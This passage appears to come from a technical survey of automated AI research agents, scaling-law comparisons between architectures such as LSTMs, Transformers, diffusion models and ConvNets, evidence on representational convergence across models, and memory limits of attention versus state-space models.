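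Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how far agents depart from human designs. They collected 327 human entries for six tasks, such as classifying birds and forecasting the weather, broke each method into modules, and listed the options for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. Six agents worked on each task, with and without human papers and code, which made 72 combinations. Each had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and up to ten attempts.

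In 10 of the 72 combinations, an agent matched or beat the best human result, but 8 of those were on one task, recognising emotions in text. Of all the methods the agents produced, 45.3% matched a human method in every module, and another 28.4% differed in only one. Just 3.2% didn't fit the modules at all. The agents tried a median of only 3.5 distinct designs per combination and rarely searched the internet for existing methods.

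These figures may make the agents look less original than they are. About 5% of the agents' choices were new options within existing modules, which still counted as inside the human space. More importantly, no human method in the collection could fall outside the space, because the researchers built the space from those methods. A fairer comparison would build the space from papers published before a certain date and count how many later human papers fall outside it. Perhaps few would, since most human research also recombines known parts.

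When agents did try something new, it usually performed badly. None of the 23 methods outside the human space ranked in the top quarter for its task. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) tested agents on computer hardware design and found only one design it judged novel, a rule for what a processor should discard from its fast memory, which did worse than a standard rule. *The AI Telco Engineer* (2026) found that agents designing wireless algorithms tended to produce variations of the classical solution wherever a strong one existed. But new designs have to compete with mature ones, so these failures show that it is hard to move away from an established design, not how good the alternatives could become with more development.

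The rules of the search can matter as much as the model. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin ran for ten weeks got about four-fifths of its improvement on CIFAR-10 from the first change it kept. Later, it repeatedly called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it went on proposing small variations of its current best design. It never went back to a branch it had discarded, and it became more cautious after a bold idea failed. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this to the hill-climbing rule they gave it.

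After they expanded what the agent could do, the share of its proposals that changed code, rather than just settings, rose from 5% to 76%, but most of the mechanisms it then added were adapted from published ones. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model chooses the starting design and the space around it, and an ordinary search program then searches that space. The model thus makes the choice that people made when they built the catalogues. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest reserving some experiments for bold ideas and developing separate branches in parallel, but they haven't yet tested whether an agent working this way would find a new kind of design.

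## Network designs compared at equal training compute

The designs in the image-classifier catalogues were similar to one another. To compare designs that differ more, researchers usually hold training compute equal, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in training. They train each design at several compute budgets, fit a curve to its losses, and read off the compute multiple, which is how many times as much compute one design needs as another to reach the same loss. The main question is whether that multiple stays constant or grows with scale.

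### Power laws

The loss of a neural network usually falls with compute along a curve called a power law:

L = L₀ + aC^(−b)

Here C is the training compute and L₀ is the loss that no design can avoid. The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent b sets how fast the avoidable part of the loss falls. Language models have small exponents. If b is 0.1, ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable loss by 21%, and halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much compute. If b is 0.05, halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

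To find the compute multiple, set the avoidable losses of two designs equal and solve for the compute that each one needs. If both have the same exponent b, the result is

C₂/C₁ = (a₂/a₁)^(1/b)

Compute doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the multiple is the same at every scale. It can still be large. If b is 0.1 and the second design's coefficient is only 10% higher, the multiple is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

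If the exponents differ, the multiple depends on the budget:

C₂/C₁ is proportional to C₁^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

With exponents of 0.10 and 0.05, every tenfold increase in the first design's budget makes the multiple ten times larger. With exponents of 0.10 and 0.095, the multiple grows by only 13% for each tenfold increase. The multiple can therefore grow without limit but too slowly to matter at any budget a developer could afford.

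Exponents from different studies are hard to compare, because some researchers subtract L₀ before fitting and others don't. Suppose ten times as much compute lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.8. Without subtracting L₀, the exponent is log₁₀(3.0/2.8), or 0.03. Subtracting an L₀ of 1.9 leaves an avoidable loss that falls from 1.1 to 0.9, which gives an exponent of 0.087. The safest comparisons are between designs that the same researchers trained in the same way, with loss curves fitted by the same method.

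### The LSTM and the Transformer

The LSTM, the leading kind of network for text before the Transformer, keeps a running memory of the pieces of text, or tokens, that it has read. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, after subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9. These exponents explain why the LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. The avoidable losses at those levels were 3.4 and 2.5, so the multiple should grow by a factor of

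(3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093) ≈ 3.6

between them, and 29/7.9 is about 3.7. With these exponents, the multiple a little more than doubles each time the Transformer's budget grows tenfold.

Unlike the switch from the LSTM, which made the curve steeper, small changes to the Transformer mostly lowered its curve in this study. The researchers undid four changes that had become standard since 2017, including how the network represents the position of each token and how it keeps its internal numbers within a reasonable range. The older version's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Taken literally, this difference would increase the multiple by less than a factor of two as compute grew a millionfold. Replacing the usual optimizer with an older one also made little difference to the exponent.

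A steeper curve can be hard to notice in small trials, which could therefore favour the wrong design. If we extend the two fitted curves backwards, they cross at around 10¹³ operations, and the LSTM would look better at smaller budgets. The exact crossing point means little, because it is far below the range that Gundlach and colleagues fitted.

They also reconstructed how much more efficient language-model training became between 2012 and 2023. At 2023 budgets, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM, from three sources:

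| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The gains multiply, so a fair way to calculate each source's share is to use logarithms. By this measure, the first two sources, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

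The second source of a growing multiple is a change in the training recipe. Influential advice from 2020 was to spend most of any extra compute on a larger network, but researchers later found that it was better to increase the network's size and its training text at the same rate. Once budgets are large enough, a Transformer trained by the old advice falls further behind one with the same architecture trained by the new advice as compute grows. So a growing multiple doesn't prove that the architecture is the cause.

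The choice of baseline also affects how fast the field seems to be advancing. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Much of the apparent progress over LSTMs arises because LSTMs become less efficient relative to Transformers as scale increases.

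These estimates are extrapolated from small experiments. The Transformers had at most 29 million weights and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million, while the 2023 estimate is for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, far beyond any of these training runs. To test how sensitive the extrapolation is, the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The direction of the result did not change, but the figure of 3,360 is very rough.

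The LSTM was also a plain one, with a single layer, because a two-layer version did worse at every size the researchers tried. But their training procedure traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could use 128, and this may have held the LSTM back. Their tests of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, show how much such choices matter. The best small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings recommended in earlier work, and 5.9 without dropout. If the LSTM's fitted law held at that scale, making up this difference would take about eight times as much compute. The researchers removed dropout, but keeping it would have made the LSTM look much worse in the comparison.

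### Whether designs can change the exponent

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of today's language models come from general mechanisms that most details of data and architecture don't affect. If they are right, most new designs can change only the coefficient, and their compute multiples will stay constant. Their formula divides the loss into an unavoidable part and three parts that shrink:

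L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

Here τ is the length of training, adjusted for step size, m is the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), and ℓ is its number of layers.

The one-third exponent for training time comes from softmax, the function a language model uses to convert its scores into probabilities. As the model's predictions approach certainty, the slope of the loss shrinks in a regular way, which slows learning. The width term arises because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Widening the network reduces this interference proportionally. The depth term arises because the layers of a Transformer do similar work. They behave more like repeated estimates whose errors average out than like steps in a long chain.

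The exponent for compute follows from these:

1. A Transformer has about 12m²ℓ weights. If width and depth grow together, the number of weights N grows as m³, so the width and depth terms fall as N^(−1/3).
2. Longer training usually means more text, so the first term falls as D^(−1/3), where D is the number of training tokens.
3. Training takes about 6ND operations. The best way to spend a larger budget is to increase N and D at the same rate, so each grows as C^(1/2).
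4. The avoidable loss therefore falls as C^(−1/6).

With an exponent of 1/6, a design whose coefficient is 10% higher needs 1.1⁶, or about 1.8 times, as much compute at every scale.

Liu and Gore checked the formula against published losses from three model families, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, which are all Transformers, not LSTMs. The formula fitted well. When they let the exponent for training time vary freely in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Pythia, which covers a limited range of sizes, gives weaker evidence on width and depth, but the other two families support the formula on both.

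Their predicted exponent of 0.167 is well above the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers. The two results may be compatible, because the formula should hold only for large, well-trained networks, and those Transformers were tiny. The exponent also depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens. Other studies of Transformers have found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 and of 0.154.

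The more common explanation of scaling laws is that the exponents come from the data. Some facts and patterns in language are very common and many more are rare, and a network learns the common ones first. If their frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss. In some versions of this theory, the architecture has no effect on the exponent, so the compute needed by two designs trained on the same text would again differ by a constant multiple, while in other versions the architecture helps determine the exponent. The LSTM result is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the data determines the exponent, unless poor tuning explains it. The result is easier to reconcile with the view of Liu and Gore, who expect several classes of design, each with its own exponents. They hope that studying the present class will help researchers find a better one.

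Recent changes to the Transformer mostly seem to change the coefficient of its scaling law. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) tested three ways of altering the connections that carry information past each layer. The changes reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by factors of 1.58, 1.35 and 1.30, averaged over four model sizes. These savings are useful, but even the largest equals only about four months of growth in training compute if that compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

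Outside language, at least one group reports a change in the exponent. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) redesigned an attention-based network that predicts what users will want from what they did before. The new version's training exponent was 3.09 times as large as the old one's, so an improvement that took a million times as much compute with the old version would take about a hundred times as much with the new one. A form of attention that needs less compute, tested separately, raised the exponent by a factor of 1.39. So the exponent isn't fixed for every attention-based network and task, but this result doesn't show that it can be changed for language.

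### A modern descendant of the LSTM

The old LSTM's growing disadvantage does not apply to every network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern network of this kind, the xLSTM, with Transformers in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion weights and up to 2 trillion tokens of text. At equal compute, the xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget tested, over a range of almost five powers of ten.

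The exponents were nearly equal. At 22 training tokens per weight, the xLSTM's exponent was 0.047 and the Transformer's was 0.050. At 110 tokens per weight, they were 0.046 and 0.047. These fits don't subtract an unavoidable loss, so their exponents aren't directly comparable with the earlier values of 0.067 and 0.093. But the old LSTM's exponent was 28% below the Transformer's, while the xLSTM's was at most 6% below. If the 6% gap is real, the xLSTM's advantage would slowly shrink as training budgets grow.

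The xLSTM's advantage comes mainly from using less compute. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. An xLSTM updates a memory of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The main experiments used texts of 8,192 tokens, and the compute saved on attention could go toward a larger network. When Beck and colleagues compared networks at the best size for each compute budget, Transformers and xLSTMs with the same number of weights had about the same loss, but the xLSTMs took less compute to train, and this advantage grew with the length of the text.

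This result calls for caution because some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind the xLSTM, and they trained both designs with a recipe derived from one for a large xLSTM. In most other comparisons, the Transformer benefits from familiar settings. The researchers also measured only loss. A fixed-size memory can't keep every detail of an arbitrarily long text, but loss is averaged over all tokens and may barely show this weakness. Still, the study covers far larger networks than the LSTM experiments did, and it shows that a running memory doesn't by itself make a design fall far behind.

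However, the xLSTM in effect keeps much of the Transformer and replaces attention, so it is not a fully separate success. It alternates its memory layers with the same kind of simple layers that a Transformer places between its attention layers, and it processes training text in parallel chunks, whereas the old LSTM had to go token by token. The comparison therefore shows that attention can be replaced, at least as measured by loss, but provides less evidence about whether the rest of the Transformer can be.

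### Filling in blanks instead of writing left to right

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. It is trained to predict a random share of the tokens in a text, which are hidden, from the rest. Its main attraction is speed, since it can often fill in several blanks at once.

The drawback is that diffusion models take more compute to train. A 2025 study by Shen Nie and colleagues found that a masked diffusion model needed about 16 times as much compute as a left-to-right model to reach the same loss. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) reduced this to about 14 times by using a steadier version of the training loss. They also measured two other kinds of diffusion model. Duo, which replaces tokens with random ones instead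 of blanks so that it can correct its own earlier choices, needed about 23 times as much compute as the left-to-right model. Eso-LM, which can reuse more of its earlier calculations while writing, needed about 32 times as much. All three had scaling exponents similar to the left-to-right model's, so these multiples should stay roughly constant as compute grows.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, investigated how much of the gap came from outdated methods. They trained about 1,700 models of ten kinds, at five budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and changed one thing at a time:

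| Version of the diffusion model | Compute multiple | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, old scoring method | 17.8 | |
| Same models, scored in the order they really use | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| Text written in blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| Separate layers for reading and filling in | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The first reduction in the gap came from scoring the same models differently. A diffusion model's score is usually an average over random orders of filling in the blanks, but in practice the model normally fills in tokens in order of confidence, most confident first. Scoring the models in that order gave a lower loss, so part of the original gap came from the scoring method.

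The next two reductions came from better design. In block diffusion, the model generates blocks of text from left to right but fills in the tokens within each block in any order. Each training step takes about twice as much compute, because the network processes both a clean and a masked copy of the text, but the lower loss more than made up for this. Dividing the layers into one group that processes the finished text and another that fills in the current block then removed much of the extra compute.

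The last two reductions are harder to attribute to diffusion, because smaller blocks make the design more like a left-to-right model, and a model that writes in blocks of one token is a left-to-right model. Going from blocks of 32 to blocks of 4 accounts for a factor of 2.6 out of a total of 5.9, or more than half of the narrowing on a log scale. The figure of 7.8 for blocks of 32 is therefore a fairer measure of how well a distinct design can do than the 3.0 for blocks of 4, though even the model with blocks of 32 writes partly from left to right.

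We can reproduce the last multiple from the fitted laws, which don't subtract an unavoidable loss:

left-to-right model: L = 40.95 × C^(−0.0618)

diffusion model with blocks of 4: L = 45.50 × C^(−0.0627)

With 10²⁰ operations, the diffusion model reaches a loss of

45.50 × (10²⁰)^(−0.0627) ≈ 2.535

The left-to-right model reaches the same loss with

C = (40.95/2.535)^(1/0.0618) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

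The multiple is therefore 10²⁰ / (3.6 × 10¹⁹), or about 2.8. Wang and colleagues report 3.0. The difference comes from rounding, since an error in the fourth decimal place of an exponent can change the answer by several per cent. At 10²⁰ operations, the left-to-right model's loss is 2.38, so a gap of less than 7% in loss is equivalent to a threefold gap in compute.

Most of the diffusion models had slightly larger exponents than the left-to-right model, so they would eventually catch up if the fitted trends held at every scale. The exponent is 0.0659 for the original masked model and 0.0618 for the left-to-right model. At those rates, the masked model would go from needing 12.8 times as much compute as the left-to-right model to needing the same amount only after its budget had grown by a further factor of about 10^17, so the multiple is constant for practical purposes.

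The researchers also tested two of the newer designs at 3 × 10²⁰ operations, three times the largest budget used in the fits. All the losses, including the left-to-right model's, were about 1% higher than predicted, probably because the fits left out the unavoidable loss. But the gaps between designs were close to the predictions. With blocks of 16, for example, the predicted gap was 0.257 and the measured gap was 0.262.

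If training budgets grow about fourfold a year, a multiple of 17.8 puts a design roughly two years behind, 7.8 about a year and a half, and 3.0 about nine months. None of these gaps limits what a design can eventually achieve. As with the optimizers compared earlier, the measured gap partly reflects how much work each design has received. Researchers have spent years refining left-to-right models, whereas much of the improvement in diffusion models came from methods published in 2025 and 2026. Wang and colleagues used one random seed and the same learning rate and batch size for every model, so further tuning could change the multiples again. They could rise or fall, because the left-to-right model was left unchanged and better versions of it exist.

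The comparison also assumes that compute, rather than data, limits training. According to two studies that Wang and colleagues cite, masked diffusion models eventually overtake left-to-right models when text is scarce and a network must train on the same text many times. Masked diffusion hides different tokens on each pass, so the same text provides many different prediction tasks. The leading design can therefore depend on whether developers run out of compute or data first.

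A lower loss doesn't always mean greater ability, either. Sahoo and colleagues trained a left-to-right model and three diffusion models (Duo, a masked model and Eso-LM) with 1.7 billion weights each on 2.1 trillion tokens, then trained them further on school-level mathematics problems. Duo solved 65.8% of 1,319 test problems, the left-to-right model 62.9%, the masked model 58.8% and Eso-LM 33.4%. Duo's lead over the left-to-right model could be due to chance. Its lead over the masked model is too large for that, even though the masked model needed less compute than Duo to reach a given loss. On six multiple-choice tests without the extra training, the left-to-right model was best every time, often by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues found that average accuracy on eight tests was mostly higher when the loss was lower. So compute multiples based on loss are a reasonable guide to broad ability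 at these sizes, but they can rank two designs wrongly for a particular skill.

A model's architecture is a separate choice from its training objective and the way it writes. In *DiffuMamba*, Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues (2026) replaced attention in a masked diffusion model with a state-space network, another design with a running memory, and performance on standard tests held up at sizes of up to 1.3 billion weights. A pairing of architecture and objective that nobody has developed much may look worse than it could be.

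### Convolution and attention for images

Image recognition has a longer record of one design catching up with another. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, led the field for most of the 2010s. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. When trained on a very large collection of photographs, it matched the performance of convolutional networks with between a quarter and half of the compute. Many researchers concluded that attention scaled better than convolution.

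The convolutional networks in that comparison were ResNets, a design from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated the design and found that it matched or beat a leading vision Transformer of similar size after training on a large dataset. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention, and the resulting network almost matched the best convolutional network in half the training time.

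Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, made the comparison at much larger budgets. They took a convolutional design called NFNet, which dated from about the same time as the first vision Transformers, and left its architecture unchanged. They trained it on about 4 billion labelled images, then adapted it to ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They estimated how long published vision Transformers would take to train on the same kind of chip:

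| Network | Type | Training time (thousand core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

NFNet and vision Transformers achieve nearly equal results. NFNet's loss also followed a power law for compute budgets from 400 to 110,000 core hours, with no sign of levelling off. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that vision Transformers are better in a fair comparison. They think compute and data matter most, provided the network is sensibly designed.

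The compute match is approximate because core hours measure time on a particular chip, not arithmetic operations, and the researchers estimated NFNet's training times by eye from its typical speed. They had also optimised NFNet for that chip, and it does less well on others. The vision Transformers trained on a somewhat smaller image collection. These differences could hide an advantage of perhaps 1.5 or 2 times for one design, but they would have to be much larger to hide an advantage that grows steadily with scale. The test is also nearly saturated, so accuracy on it is a poor way to distinguish the two designs.

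Newer comparisons don't all favour attention either. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a modern convolutional network consistently beat a vision Transformer at classifying chest X-rays of adults when the researchers adjusted all the weights for the task. They didn't match the networks on total training compute, so the result is evidence about which is more useful for X-rays, but not about how efficiently either learns.

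Plain multilayer networks are a harder test of whether many designs can work, because they have neither convolution nor attention. A convolutional network that learns to detect an edge in one corner of an image can detect it everywhere. A plain network has separate weights for each pixel, so it has to learn about edges in each place separately. It would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) found that scale can compensate for this lack of structure, and that plain networks use extra compute best when more of it goes into training examples. This suggests that built-in knowledge about images reduces the compute and data needed but isn't strictly necessary. The evidence is weaker than NFNet's, because it shows that plain networks improve with scale, not that they match other designs at equal compute.

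In vision, the training recipe can matter far more than the choice between convolution and attention. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) trained Transformers to predict images one pixel at a time, much as language models predict text. From runs of up to about 10²⁰ operations, the researchers estimated that this recipe would need 10²⁴ operations to reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Two established recipes, which also use Transformers, reach comparable accuracy with 4.6 × 10²⁰ and 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Next-pixel training would therefore need about 2,000 to 5,000 times as much compute, although this estimate depends on extrapolating over four powers of ten. The researchers still expect next-pixel training at that scale to become feasible within five years. A team that tried only this recipe at today's usual compute budgets could easily blame the Transformer for a compute requirement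 that comes from the training recipe.

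## What independently built models have in common

Comparisons at equal compute show how well two designs predict text or label images, but not whether they do it in the same way. To investigate that, researchers can compare the networks' representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces from an input. If networks with different architectures, data and objectives form similar representations, then many designs may lead to the same solution. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more varied data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, much as networks are trained on photographs and sentences that come from the same world.

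### How to tell whether two models are alike

Researchers can't compare the numbers directly, because one network's list may be longer than another's or hold the same information in a different order. They can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues did this for vision models and language models as follows:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
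2. Give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model.
3. For each item, list the ten other items with the closest representations in the vision model, and make the same list for the language model.
4. Count the items that appear on both lists, divide by ten, and average over all 1,024 items.

If two of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a lighthouse also have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the score for that item is 0.2. Identical representations would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. Better language models scored higher against vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, about 16 times chance. At that score, more than eight of every ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

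"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. Other researchers connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, which converts the vision model's output into input for the language model using only weighted sums. The combined system could describe pictures, which would be hard if the two models organised their information in completely different ways.

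Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why independently built models form similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the options. A larger network is more likely to be able to form the best representation, whatever its architecture. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow.

They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. The learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell whether they come from nearby moments or from unrelated ones. The best solution makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

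log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%. Their similarity is ln(0.005/(0.01 × 0.01)) = ln 50, or about 3.9. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures occur together as often as the sentences do, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences arrive at the same similarities.

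Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. A photograph has many possible captions, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions made the representations of vision and language models more similar, as they would expect if missing information partly explains the differences.

The training method also affects how much models have in common. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict the representation of one view of a scene from another view. The paper proves that such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation if both views in each training pair show the same scene. Ordinary text prediction pairs parts of one document, which meets this condition poorly. According to the paper,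 this is why language models come to resemble vision models only at large scale.

### What survives stricter tests

Similarity scores can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with shared knowledge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that on some measures even unrelated networks look more alike as they get wider. Deeper networks have an advantage too, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the score many times. They then set a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed:

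corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With an observed score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20. Anything below the threshold counts as zero.

The correction changed the result for measures that compare the overall pattern of similarities. On one of these, CKA, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things they place close together, but not on how far apart they place everything.

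Even that agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Enlarging the collection to 15 million items reduced the score for agreement between text and pictures from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection didn't make agreement impossible. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection's size, the agreement between text and pictures held steady as the collection grew. Across 55 language models, they also found that recent gains on reasoning tests brought no matching gain in similarity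 to vision models.

Three later papers complicate these findings. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting a best score taken over many layers can itself remove the overall trend, so whether models converge in the overall pattern remains an open question. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that newer language models continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative, although they remain much less similar to vision models than models of the same kind are to each other. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models agree strongly with one another on the overall pattern and less on close neighbours, roughly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found between text and pictures.

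The best-supported claim is that models trained separately learn many of the same broad categories, and that models trained on the same kind of data have much more in common. This is some evidence that different designs learn similar content, but it doesn't establish that they are all approaching one complete representation.

### Five language models and the visual cortex

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared four small Transformers from four organisations with Mamba, a state-space model of similar size. They gave all five models the same short texts and found each text's nearest neighbour in each model. At the final layer, two models gave the same nearest neighbour 32% of the time on one set of texts and 41% on another, compared with 0.6% expected by chance.

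They then built a shared space by reducing each model's representations to 100 numbers, rotating each model's set of points to fit the average of all five, recalculating the average, and repeating until nothing changed. A rotation can't stretch or bend a set of points, so it can do little to force a match. To test the space, they took a text they hadn't used to build it, found its position according to one model, and looked for the nearest of 32 texts according to another. The nearest was the same text 91% of the time on one set and 93% on the other.

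Mamba resembled the Transformers less than they resembled each other. On the first set of texts, it shared a nearest neighbour with a Transformer 23% of the time, compared with 39% for two Transformers. The shared space also worked poorly in the middle layers and on mathematical notation. Among factual questions alone, Gabriel and colleagues found no detectable sign that a question's position in the space predicted whether Pythia, one of the Transformers, would answer correctly. Position had seemed predictive when arithmetic questions were included, but only because it revealed the type of question, and Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly.

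Comparing models with brains partly avoids the problem that AI laboratories copy one another, because brains developed independently of the models. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* compares more than 600 vision models with eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people looking at pictures. For each model, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts brain responses from one layer of the network, then tested it on new pictures. As training increased, the gaps in prediction accuracy between architecture families shrank, and many families ended at similar levels.

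Two models can predict brain activity equally well while capturing different parts of it, so equal scores don't show that the models came to resemble each other. The scores also levelled off, and differences between models are hard to see near a plateau. Further training on brain recordings raised the scores of a network that had already finished its ordinary training, usually by more when there were more recordings, so the plateau isn't a limit of the measure or of the networks. Much of it seems to come from a training recipe that these architectures share.

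### Similar representations, unequal abilities

Models may represent a problem similarly but solve it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations agreed while they read a problem and diverged while they wrote an answer. The representations were also more alike on problems the models tended to fail than on those they tended to solve. The paper attributes this to hard problems spreading attention thinly over the text, which makes the representations look alike whatever each model has learned. Close agreement can therefore be a sign that the models are failing at the problem.

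Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, tested for a gap in one particular ability. They used three families of models that had trained on the same collection of text, divided into tokens in the same way. Pythia uses attention, while Mamba and RWKV keep running memories of different kinds. The researchers put 16 facts near the start of a text of 1,900 tokens and asked for one of them at the end. With about 2.8 billion weights each, the models answered correctly this often:

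| Model | Memory | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Attention over the whole text | 0.345 |
| Mamba | Fixed size | 0.05 |
| RWKV | Fixed size | 0.00 |

Representations in the three families became more alike as the models grew. But across 74 pairs of models from different families, the more similar pairs tended to have larger gaps in retrieval, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Controlling for model size reduced the correlation to 0.30. Similar representations therefore don't guarantee similar abilities, though the comparison can't prove what caused the gaps because these public models differ in more than their memory.

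### A growing memory and a fixed one

Attention keeps a record of every token. For each one, every attention layer stores two sets of numbers, a key for finding the token again and a value to use once it is found. The memory needed per token is

2 × attention layers × key–value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 70B, a large Transformer from Meta, has a key-value cache of 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 305 GiB for a million tokens.

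A state-space model replaces the record with a running summary:

new memory = A × old memory + B × new token

It then computes its output from the memory. If A were always 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, after 50 more tokens. Mamba adjusts its update to the input, so it can keep some information for longer, but all of it still has to fit in the same fixed-size memory.

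*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among models with a billion weights reading 8,192 tokens, the Transformer needs 256 MiB of memory and Mamba needs 13.4 MiB. For a text sixteen times as long, the Transformer would need 4,096 MiB, while Mamba would still need 13.4 MiB.

### Does each design have a ceiling?

Chen and colleagues argue that attention and running memories each have a ceiling when used alone, and that a combination can pass both. They assume a fixed number of layers, a fixed budget for each token, no written reasoning and no tools. Their claims have very different standing:

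| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A fixed-size memory can't keep an unlimited number of unrelated facts | Proved |
| Attention over a fixed window can't retrieve what has left the window | Proved |
| Attention with a fixed number of layers can't follow every chain of changes, however long | Conditional on an unproved conjecture about circuits |
| Some combination of the two can do both jobs | Proved by construction, if the labels of the facts stay distinguishable |
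| The field is converging on such combinations | Conjectured |

The proof about fixed memory is a counting argument. Suppose a text contains N unrelated facts of b bits each, and the memory holds B bits. The model has to fill its memory before it knows which fact it will need, so on average it can keep at most B/N bits about each. Its chance of error is then at least

1 − B/(Nb) − 1/b

With 1,000 facts of 20 bits each and a memory of 5,000 bits, that is 1 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 70%, which training cannot reduce.

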